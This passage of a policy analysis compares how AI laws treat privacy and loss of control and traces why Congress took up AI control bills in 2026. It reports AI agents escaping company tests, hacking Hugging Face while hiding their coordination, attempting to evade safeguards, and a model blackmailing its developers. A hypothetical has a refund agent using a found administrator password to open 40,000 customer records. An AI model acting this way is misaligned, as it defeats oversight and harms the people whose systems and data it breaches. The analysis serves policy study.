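Public fear alone does not seem to explain why privacy laws are stricter in Europe than in the United States. The EU has a general data protection law and bans some AI surveillance, while Congress has never passed a general privacy law covering private companies. Yet in the Ipsos survey, North Americans were slightly more likely than Europeans to expect AI to reduce privacy.

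Laws could also affect how much people worry about a risk. Europeans were less concerned about online privacy than people in any other region, and one reason may be that they already had more legal protection. In Wlezien's terms, they may value privacy highly but be closer to having what they want. People who demanded a strong law could then look unconcerned in polls taken after it passed.

American law on loss of control lags behind what people say they want. Most Americans want the federal government to make human control of AI a high priority, but the three frontier AI laws are all state laws, and Congress was still considering bills on the subject in autumn 2026. The state laws mostly require developers to document and report risks, and the public's preference for human control suggests that many people would want stronger rules.

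European law gives more attention to loss of control, but this is hard to trace to voters. Surveys in wealthy countries had found widespread fear of losing control of AI before the EU adopted its code of practice. But independent experts drafted the code, and loss of control was already familiar to AI safety researchers. The code would probably have included this risk even if the public had never thought about it.

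China is the hardest case to interpret. Its facial recognition rules, in force since June 2025, require organisations to use the technology only for a specific and necessary purpose, and to offer another way of confirming identity when one would work. An organisation that stores the facial data of at least 100,000 people must register with the authorities. But Chinese law also allows cameras in public places for public security, so people have more protection against facial recognition by shops than by the police. China's 2023 rules on generative AI focus largely on the content chatbots produce, and its national guidance on loss of control over AI is not binding.

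These laws could equally reflect a public that worries about companies but trusts the state, or a government that wants to restrain companies but not itself. Without reliable polls on state surveillance in China, we can't use public opinion to tell which explanation is right.

### Other explanations for the pattern

In the United States, privacy is one of the risks that federal AI documents mention most, but very few new state AI laws are about it. Existing privacy law may explain much of this difference. When general rules already exist, a bill's drafter can mention privacy in a sentence and leave the details to those rules. About twenty states have a general consumer privacy law, and legislators there may see less need for another one about AI. If this explanation is right, counting only AI laws would underestimate how much lawmakers have done about privacy.

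Hung and colleagues suggest that lawmakers more readily address risks that regulators already have categories for, such as privacy and cybersecurity. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* similarly argues that control came first in its own ranking because AI companies already test their models and publish the results. The idea is plausible but too flexible, because it can explain both high coverage of privacy in one set of documents and high coverage of control in another. To test it, researchers would first have to record which legal tools existed for each risk and then look at which risks lawmakers addressed.

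California's experience comes closer to such a test. SB 53's findings state that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and the law made it compulsory to publish and follow them. A shutdown requirement, which developers had not already adopted to a comparable extent, failed. The findings also credit the expert group's principles, the report to the governor and testimony at hearings. They mention that transparency would help public trust but do not cite public demand as a reason for the law. This is only modest evidence that experts and industry practice mattered more than voters did, because politicians may leave voters' influence out of a statute's findings.

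Copying is the easiest explanation to document. Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that New York replaced much of the RAISE Act's text with California's. The text published by the New York State Senate repeats the California legislature's sentence declaring its intent, changing only "but" to "and". Latham & Watkins describe the Illinois law as modelled substantially on the other two.

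The three frontier AI laws are therefore weak evidence that three separate publics demanded the same protection. State laws can resemble one another because legislators share a text, even if their voters want different things, which is also a problem for Hayden's argument. Voters may still have influenced which law New York and Illinois copied, since both states could have copied a facial recognition law instead.

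Researchers can learn more about a state's own politics from where its text departs from California's than from where the two match. For example, Illinois had no enacted state law to copy when it required annual audits, so researchers could look at who asked for that clause and when, and whether Illinois voters were more worried about AI than voters in New York.

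## Why did Congress turn to loss of control in 2026?

Congress turned to loss of control mainly because AI agents broke out of company tests and researchers inside those companies said publicly that they were frightened. These events drew attention to proposals a small group of lawmakers and advocates had already been working on. Public concern was high but changed little that year, so it may explain why lawmakers thought the subject was safe to take up, but not why so many did so in September. By early December, Congress had passed none of the bills.

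### From *The Matrix* to Mythos

On June 25, 2025, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic representative from Illinois, played a clip from *The Matrix* to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. He told his colleagues that they had seen "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". According to the committee's transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), he also described a stroke patient who could speak again with AI's help, a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to get rid of his parents, and AI that helps China's government find and arrest Uyghurs. He combined surveillance with autonomy when he said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that at least matches human abilities and can act without people, would "inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us at every turn".

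That day he and the committee's chairman introduced a bill to address the data problem by stopping federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian models. It followed an investigation into the Chinese model DeepSeek sending Americans' data to China. For the control problem, he was still working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to follow human values and the laws that apply to people.

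The committee also heard about loss of control from Mark Beall, an advocate who ran government affairs for the AI Policy Network. He said that the United States was in two races, one with China for commercial and military advantage and one toward superintelligence, which humans might be unable to control. He asked Congress to set up a classified programme to measure the risk. Members also raised the risk, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. Jill Tokuda asked whether a country that lost control of its AI could create an independent actor that the whole world would have to deal with. Neal Dunn brought up an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude had blackmailed its developers.

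That autumn, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill much like Beall's proposal. The bill would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks including loss of control. The resemblance doesn't show that they took the idea from him.

Congressional interest was still narrow at the start of 2026. *What Washington says about AGI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, used one AI model to collect every member's public statements on AI and another to score them. Only about 20 members seemed to take AGI seriously, and several of those cared mostly about beating China to it. The search found no substantial statements from 151 members. The author warns that the scores are noisy, but they would have to be very wrong for Congress to have been preoccupied with loss of control.

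Lawmakers seemed to be planning to focus on AI issues other than loss of control in 2026. The law firm publication MoFo Tech predicted in *AI Trends for 2026* that they would investigate chip exports, data centres, synthetic media, child safety and jobs. In March, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Less Hype, More Help", which steered the discussion away from doomsday scenarios and toward healthcare and manufacturing, according to Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026).

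In April, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos and limited it to selected customers because of its apparent ability to hack major institutions. A House subcommittee held a roundtable on AI on April 16. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, describes members' widely varied worries. One was alarmed that federal workers might be putting sensitive data into chatbots. Others raised AI-generated pornography, energy use, and military AI that might refuse to let soldiers use lethal force. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, said he did not think AI would kill us but wanted the government to fund safety research.

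The roundtable is poor evidence that members had begun to put loss of control ahead of privacy, because nobody there had to choose between these fears. Elsewhere in Congress, members were debating the government's surveillance powers, and a count of AI hearings would not include those debates.

By June, a month before the break-in at Hugging Face, some members of Congress were focusing on the most advanced models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill on June 4 that would require independent safety audits and incident reports, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. A day later, Bloomberg Law's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks had urged the Trump administration to prepare for AI that improves itself without human help.

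### The break-in and the resignation

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from one of its tests and hacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. More than a thousand agents took part and tried to hide their coordination, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Anthropic then disclosed three incidents in which its own models had left a test and hacked other organisations.

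On August 10, 19 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies, citing the break-ins and the threat to jobs (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). They called the break-ins a possible "canary in the coal mine" for hospitals and banks.

On September 3, Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and demanded a pause in advanced AI development. Sanders described superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control". That definition treats AI as both a mind and an agent.

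Five days later, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes his warning that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His former colleague Evan Hubinger agreed and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10%.

Courtney Rozen of Reuters reported on September 10 that the response in Congress was broader than after earlier warnings from AI company staff. It included lawmakers who had rarely been forceful in debates about AI. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session. Senator Ted Cruz, whose committee would handle a major AI bill, talked about catastrophic risks on the television show *The View*. Most calls for new rules came from Democrats, including Chris Murphy and Mark Kelly, both possible presidential candidates for 2028.

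### What happened to the bills?

By mid-September, members of Congress had at least six proposals on advanced AI, described in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) and Stanciuc's *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026).

| Sponsors | Main idea | First public | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Federal testing for risks including loss of control | Autumn 2025 | Sponsors pressing for a vote in September |
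| Obernolte and Trahan | Safety plans, audits and incident reports, with a three-year override of state laws on AI development | Draft on June 4, 2026 | Too little support for a vote in September |
| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune | A duty to take reasonable steps against catastrophic harm | Late July 2026, without a text | On hold by late October |
| Lieu and Moran | A "kill switch" in powerful models, and federal power to order shutdowns | Before Coxon resigned | Too little support for a vote in September |
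| Sanders and Casar | A ban on superintelligence | September 3, 2026 | Sanders still calling for a ban after the election |
| Kennedy | A shutdown mechanism in AI systems | Planned for September 16, 2026 | No date for a vote |

The talks between Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and the Republicans Cruz and John Thune had the best chance of producing a law, because Thune led the Senate and Cruz chaired its commerce committee. The negotiators considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that their draft would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

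On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill within a week. A day later, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by September 29, and that Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

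Republican leaders had little interest in moving faster. Johnson said that AI companies "can self-police", and President Trump called the danger a hoax. Several senators told Roll Call that their party had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at its policy lunch on September 15, a week after Coxon's warning.

Democrats won both chambers in November, but the new Congress does not meet until January. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches were still in committee. Any bill that has not passed before this Congress ends will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

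### When should each explanation show up?

Four explanations for the shift predict different timing.

| Explanation | What should happen first | How Congress should then respond |
|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | Concern or salience rises | Lawmakers follow over weeks or months, starting with those who face election soonest |
| Incidents | An AI system does something alarming | Letters and bills about that kind of harm follow within weeks |
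| Insiders' warnings | Someone with inside knowledge speaks out | Lawmakers respond within days, even without a new incident |
| Lobbying or election spending | Companies or advocates start a campaign | Lawmakers adopt the campaign's proposals, and bills stall when powerful companies object |

### Did the public move first?

Public opinion does not seem to have shifted before Congress acted. Americans' expectations of harm from AI in daily life barely changed between March and September, and the small rise in negative views that Reuters found in September coincided with Congress's response. But hardly any pollster repeated a question about loss of control during those months, so fear of rogue agents could have grown after July without showing up in the polls.

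A longer trend in public opinion fits better, because Democrats made most of the calls for rules in September, and liberals' concern about AI ending humanity grew considerably between 2023 and 2026 while conservatives' did not. But a three-year rise cannot explain why so many Democrats spoke up in the same week.

Immediate pressure from voters also does not explain the list of sponsors well. Hawley, Blumenthal, Sanders and Kennedy were not up for election in 2026. They may have been thinking about later elections or higher office, but they had less to fear from voters that November than House members, whose seats were all up for election.

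Voters may have mattered more after September. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) reports that more than half of midterm voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. That is far above the 6% who had listed AI among their top two issues a few months earlier, though a voter can call many issues major. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so it counted voters angry about electricity bills. It was taken two months after the burst of activity in Congress, which voters had seen on the news.

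The election did affect how Democrats talked about AI. In a November 19 letter to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, Senator John Hickenlooper called the next two years an "audition" for his party and named AI safety as one of three priorities (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He suggested a select committee on AI, which he said would help make Democrats "the party Americans trust". He also wanted the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable versions of themselves.

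Hickenlooper wrote that young people worried about careers, families about energy bills and farmers about water, while AI experts warned of a catastrophe. If that is how he sees it, voters gave him a reason to act on AI, and experts told him the danger included loss of control.

### Incidents and insiders

The incidents explain the early response. The August letter and the Sanders announcement both cited the attack on Hugging Face, and both came before Coxon resigned. This fits the experiments on how people react to AI, in which a machine's actions seemed to matter more than the words used to describe it. Members had watched a film about rogue AI in 2025, but in 2026 they could point to something AI agents had done.

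Still, the break-in alone did not get a broad response. About seven weeks after July's disclosures began, the members pressing hardest were mostly progressive Democrats and a few senators already interested in the subject. Others joined within two days of Coxon's resignation. The timing strongly suggests that the resignation mattered, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the incidents, which lawmakers were still learning about. That same week, Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI about reports that its agents had made wider attempts to evade safeguards.

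In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Senator Chuck Schumer held a series of mostly closed meetings on AI that year, but Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) notes that Congress had still not meaningfully regulated AI by early 2026. The warning in 2026 was even starker, and it followed incidents that seemed to confirm it. A warning and an incident may therefore have much more effect together than either has alone. Two episodes are too few to establish this, especially since AI became far more capable between them.

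Coxon's resignation may have made talks on the Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune bill more urgent, but it cannot have started them. Whitford (2026), in *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*, quotes Klobuchar as saying on July 30 that she and Thune would advance an AI risk bill "immediately" after the August recess. Thune told Reuters that month that he had already spent "quite a while" on the bill, and aides told Roll Call that it built on one he and Klobuchar had taken through committee in the previous Congress. Semafor's sources, as relayed by IAPP, therefore give Coxon too much credit when they call his resignation the main motivation for the bill.

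At least five of the six proposals in the table also existed in some form before Coxon resigned, and at least two did before the break-in. Kingdon's account of policy windows predicts this pattern, in which solutions exist before a problem makes people want them.

Many of the sponsors had also been interested for some time. Five of the twelve in the table (42%), Sanders, Hawley, Blumenthal, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, are on the list of about 20 members who seemed to take AGI seriously in January, compared with about 4% of Congress. Part of the overlap is automatic, since Hawley and Blumenthal had already introduced their bill and so had more to say about AI. But the events of 2026 seem to have increased these members' audience more than they changed the members' minds. Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were not on the list, so the events may have influenced them more.

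### What lobbying explains

Lobbying explains the content and fate of the bills better than it explains the sudden attention.

OpenAI contacted congressional offices on September 9, the day after Coxon's announcement and about a month after the House Democrats' letter asking for hearings. On September 12, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the industry had to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, told the Associated Press that he had never seen an industry ask for regulation like this. These appeals may have reassured some lawmakers that a law would not hurt American companies, but they came too late to have caused Congress's first response.

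Companies also had reasons unrelated to rogue agents for wanting a federal law. The institute LawAI recounts that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that overrode state AI laws. Trahan finally agreed, and wrote that the announcement of Mythos had motivated her. On this account, concern about the dangers of advanced AI helped win support for an older goal. Jacobson and colleagues found something similar in Idaho, where a bail industry group helped draft a law on secret algorithms.

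A year earlier, industry money had not been enough to win an override of state AI laws. In June 2025, a group funded by Meta announced a seven-figure advertising campaign for a moratorium on such laws, but the Senate then voted almost unanimously to remove the provision, as Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) recounts.

Companies may have had more success in delaying a bill. The three senators were close to proposing theirs when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl News report relayed by Newsquawk (2026), a financial news service. If so, a company whose staff had warned the public about extinction held up a bill on catastrophic risk. Anthropic may have wanted different or stronger terms rather than no regulation. The report relies on unnamed sources, who may have preferred to blame a company rather than the senators.

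Campaign groups were active throughout. Beall, who had testified about loss of control in June 2025, also spoke at the April 2026 roundtable. On September 16, a coalition including Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies cited the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers in asking the Senate for binding safety standards, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Advocates had been making similar requests for over a year, so their work cannot explain why Congress turned to the issue when it did, but it can explain why lawmakers had testing programmes and kill switches ready to propose.

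Election spending is harder to assess. If donations caused the shift, members who received the most money from groups concerned about AI safety should have acted sooner than similar members who received none. Researchers could check this by matching campaign finance records to the dates members first spoke about loss of control. Hawley, Blumenthal, Sanders and Kennedy were not on the 2026 ballot, which counts somewhat against this explanation too.

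None of the four explanations accounts for the difference between Hawley and Trump, who heard about the same incidents and belong to the same party. Republicans who thought regulation would help China had a reason to play down the danger, and their leaders decided what reached a vote.

### Why lawmakers' own reasons are weak evidence

Lawmakers gave many different reasons for their interest. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat pushing for a House select committee on AI, said that AI was "consistently one of the top issues" for voters he met at home. This is one of the few direct claims that voters pushed Congress, but it is weak evidence. Foster is a physicist who used neural networks in the 1990s and was worried about deceptive AI long before the break-in. Voters may be more likely to raise AI with him because he is known for his interest in it, and they may have been talking about jobs or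 data centres rather than loss of control. Foster also had a reason to say that voters wanted Congress to act, because he was arguing for a new committee.

Hawley and Blumenthal show more clearly how a stated reason can mislead. In a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they asked for a vote on their bill, saying that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about the danger. But they had introduced the bill the previous autumn, before the incidents, so the swarms were a reason to vote on it in September but could not have been why they wrote it.

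Senator Mark Warner gave a more general explanation, telling the Associated Press that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment". September seemed to be such a moment, but Congress still passed nothing.

The logs that congressional offices keep of calls and letters would be better evidence, because members don't write them for an audience. If public pressure came first, messages about AI escaping human control should have increased before members' statements about it did, with the largest increases in the districts of members who acted early.

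### Did attention move away from privacy?

There is no good monthly count of hearings, speeches or bills on loss of control and on privacy for 2026. The figures from Hung and colleagues, in which privacy was far ahead of AI pursuing its own goals, stop in January.

Law firms' lists of bills are a poor substitute. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) covers only selected bills and was last updated on August 3, before the September proposals. Steptoe also changed its categories after the December 2025 edition, which had grouped personal privacy with forgery and fraud, so a simple comparison of the two editions would be misleading.

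The August list shows which bills had made progress before Coxon resigned. The only AI bill it records as law is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. The Senate had passed another bill on sexual deepfakes, and the House had passed a package on children's online safety that included rules for chatbots. More than half of the 27 bills under civil liberties and consumer protection deal with deepfakes or impersonation, and none is mainly about limiting data collection. Privacy appears elsewhere in the list, for example in the People-First Chatbot Act, which would stop companies from training chatbots on adults' conversations without their consent.

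Members were still adding privacy protections to other bills that spring. The CHATBOT Act, which Cruz and the Democrat Brian Schatz led in April, combined parental controls with privacy protections and a ban on advertising targeted at minors, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026). Another 2026 bill would have limited autonomous weapons and the use of AI to track people in the United States. Axios reports that its sponsors wrote it after a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. These bills suggest that some members saw surveillance and autonomy as parts of one problem.

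Hearings are a stricter test of lawmakers' priorities because they take up time committees could spend on something else. In September the journalist Eric Michael Garcia complained of "almost zero hearings" on AI's threats to national security, privacy or employment. Another critic pointed out that the Senate commerce committee had scheduled none on AI for the next four months. Cruz had reportedly considered holding committee votes on AI bills on July 29, but IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* reported that he had not scheduled any. Much of the new attention to loss of control therefore took the form of letters, interviews and posts, which took members little effort.

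There is good evidence that loss of control gained attention, but not that it took attention from privacy, which had already received little committee time. However, the House Democrats' letter in August, the advocates' letter in September and Hickenlooper's letter in November, which were among the main appeals for action, do not mention privacy.

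## What follows when the law favours one of these risks?

Lawmakers who focus on loss of control may neglect surveillance, or the other way around. They may also pass a law that works against one danger and assume it covers both.

Critics of doomsday warnings have mostly worried that present-day risks will be neglected. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee's near-term security concerns include cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. Most of these are forms of misuse, so a legislature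 could follow the committee's advice and still do little about surveillance.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The claim about distraction depends on several steps, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out and questions. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, which draw attention away from the harm AI already does. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment, and this then made people worry about extinction. In another version, talk of extinction makes technology executives prominent in the debate, and they distract from present harms. The paper accepts that executives could do this by resisting regulation and offering to regulate themselves, but questions whether talk of extinction made them prominent.

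*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments on whether people who read about extinction worry less about AI's other risks. The experiments ran on Prolific between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. In each experiment, one group saw five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group saw headlines about immediate harms, a third saw headlines about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that their tone would not vary with their topic.

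Participants then rated various harms. The table shows how the headlines about extinction changed the average rating, compared with no headlines.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm within ten years (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
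| Impact of immediate harm if it happened (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After correction for the large number of tests, only the two effects on existential harm and the +0.18 in Study 1 were statistically significant. In that study, reading about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing immediate harm too, which is the opposite of distraction. In Study 3, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and about equal in impact.

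The best evidence for distraction is the drop of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. Study 3 did not replicate it. Its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a drop as large as the one in Study 2. But the two studies differed in some ways. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each type, while those in Study 3 rated them all.

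These results make it unlikely that a few alarming headlines displace concern about bias or job losses. But participants rated each harm separately, so they didn't have to choose which ones to worry about. They also read the headlines only once, whereas newspaper readers may see similar ones for months. Pauketat and colleagues found that Prolific's users differ from the wider public in their views on AI, though that matters less for comparisons between randomly assigned groups.

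The risk of extinction may not attract much public attention anyway. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. They find that concern about AI rises when messages describe nearer harms such as lost jobs, unstable relationships and poor mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people, but before the break-ins of 2026 gave campaigners a concrete example of AI agents escaping a test.

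### Worry can grow, but committee time cannot

People don't have a fixed amount of worry to divide among different risks. Someone who learns that a company's AI agents attacked another business may also come to distrust the company on privacy. The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes this view in its title.

The dangers may also be connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harm AI does now could make other threats to humanity worse. For example, a government that used AI to identify and silence its critics might also silence engineers who tried to warn about a dangerous system. Reading about extinction would then give a voter who believed this another reason to fear surveillance.

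Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". The public can follow that advice more easily than a committee can. California's SB 53 went before the Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, which also deals with privacy, so an afternoon its members spend on the definition of a catastrophic risk leaves them less time for data brokers.

Even so, more attention to loss of control need not mean less for privacy. Suppose a committee holds 20 hearings a year, four of them on AI, and two of those four on privacy. If alarm about rogue agents leads it to hold eight hearings on AI, still with two on privacy, privacy's share of the AI hearings falls from 50% to 25%, but it loses no hearings. The four extra AI hearings replace hearings on other subjects, such as roads or farming. If the committee instead keeps to four AI hearings and gives three to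 loss of control, privacy's share also falls to 25%, but privacy loses one hearing. A researcher who looked only at shares would report displacement in both cases.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments leave open how talk of extinction affects institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make well-documented harms less visible. To test this claim, researchers would need to record how many hearings, staff and enforcement lawyers each risk gets over several years.

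### Why one remedy does not cover both dangers

Privacy laws mostly rely on notice, consent and limits on data. Companies must tell people what they collect, let them refuse, and collect and keep no more than they need. All three rules can reduce surveillance and the damage from leaks, but even an excellent privacy notice doesn't make a system follow instructions.

Frontier AI laws have the opposite gap. An employer that used AI to read every message its staff send would fall far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. The law's definition of catastrophic risk, as given in AGORA, also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so the law does almost nothing for a person whose main fear is that federal agencies will use AI to watch people.

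SB 53 also gives developers much freedom in how they prevent loss of control. In February 2026 the watchdog group Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, described the law's requirements to Fortune (2026) as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Johnston had a reason to stress how little the law requires, since that made the alleged violation look worse, but the law does let each large developer set its own thresholds for danger.

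#### One disobedient agent under two laws

A hypothetical case shows what each kind of law would do. A British furniture retailer uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent runs on a frontier model from a developer in California. The retailer tells it to open only the records of customers who have asked for a refund. While looking for a pattern in late deliveries, the agent finds an administrator's password in a shared file and uses it to open 40,000 other customers' records. It sends nothing outside the company and injures nobody.

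Under British data protection law, the retailer is responsible. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, explains in *Data protection and privacy risks* that companies cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the agent. Before using the agent, the retailer had to define why it needed personal information, tell customers, and limit the agent's access to what that purpose required. If the risk to customers was high, it also had to write an impact assessment. Security engineers would add that a refund agent should never have been able to reach an administrator's password. The retailer would probably have to report the incident to the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk.

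These duties might well prevent a repeat at this retailer. But they would not reveal whether the model tends to get around restrictions, and the retailer could comply by deleting the password from the shared file. The developer could then sell the same model to a port, where it might ignore an instruction about a crane. Data protection law would not cover that failure, because it involves no personal information.

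California's law applies to the developer, which had to publish the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them when it released the model. A large developer also had to publish a risk summary. The developer would probably not have to report what happened at the retailer. The agent's loss of control caused no death or bodily injury. If the agent deceived anyone, it was the retailer, and only deception of the developer counts under the law. An employee of the retailer could use the state's reporting channel for the public, but would be asked why the incident qualifies as critical, and officials would not have to review the report.

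Small changes to the story produce different results:

| What happens | UK data protection law | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens records it was told to leave alone | The retailer is responsible | Probably no report |
| The retailer tells the agent to open every record | The retailer may be using more data than it needs | No report |
| The agent ignores instructions on a computer with no personal data | Does not apply | Probably no report |
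| The agent deceives its developer's monitoring, making a catastrophe materially more likely | Applies only to any personal data | The developer must report it |
| The agent escapes control and injures a warehouse worker | Applies only to any personal data | The developer must report it |

Neither law deals well with an AI agent that disobeys but touches no personal data and hurts nobody. Such near misses may be the most useful warnings of something worse. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, amendments to SB 53 narrowed some categories of critical incident to incidents that "actually result in harm".

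The two approaches overlap. Restricting an agent to the files it needs protects customers' privacy and also limits what the agent can do if it stops obeying. A well-enforced privacy law may therefore protect better against everyday disobedience by agents inside ordinary companies than a frontier AI law would, even though nobody wrote it for that purpose.

#### What California used after a real loss of control

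The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a much larger version of the same problem. OpenAI's agents got into five customer datasets there, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November under the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which are general laws that predate AI. The suit seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant and court orders to end the alleged practices. Nobody was injured, so the attack would not have met SB 53's test for a loss of control.

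A lawyer may prefer to describe AI as a dangerous product even when it has escaped its developer's control, because the more independent the agents seem, the easier it is for a company to say that the attack was not its fault. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI and argues that the attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. The ICO similarly writes that AI agents will not have intentions within the next two to five years and that organisations remain responsible for them.

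This complicates the hypothesis that the public's picture of AI shapes the law. Voters who see AI as an agent may create the demand for action, while the officials who act see it as something closer to a tool.

### Italy acts first on privacy

Italy effectively took ChatGPT offline while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. On March 20, 2023, a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, according to PPC Land. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority issued an emergency order temporarily barring OpenAI from processing Italians' personal data. The authority had also been concerned about false information on real people and about children receiving unsuitable answers, according to its later decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy, the European Audiovisual Observatory reported.

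In April the authority said it would lift the order if OpenAI met a list of conditions, set out in Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*. OpenAI had to:

- explain how it processed data and name a valid legal basis for training on users' information
- let people correct or erase false statements about them, and object to the use of their data for training, even if they had never used ChatGPT
- ask users their age, and later introduce a system to keep out children under 13
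- run a public information campaign on radio, on television, in newspapers and online

None of these conditions addressed whether the model followed instructions or whether OpenAI could correct it if it did not. That was reasonable for a chatbot that mostly answered questions, and a data protection authority has no general power to regulate matters outside data protection. Regulators can apply an existing law to a new technology within days, and they will apply it to the harms it was written for. Italy's order is therefore poor evidence that Italians feared for their privacy more than they feared losing control of AI.

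OpenAI responded to the order within weeks by introducing a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The authority did not fine OpenAI until November 2024, 19 months after the order. The €15 million fine was the first on generative AI under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024).

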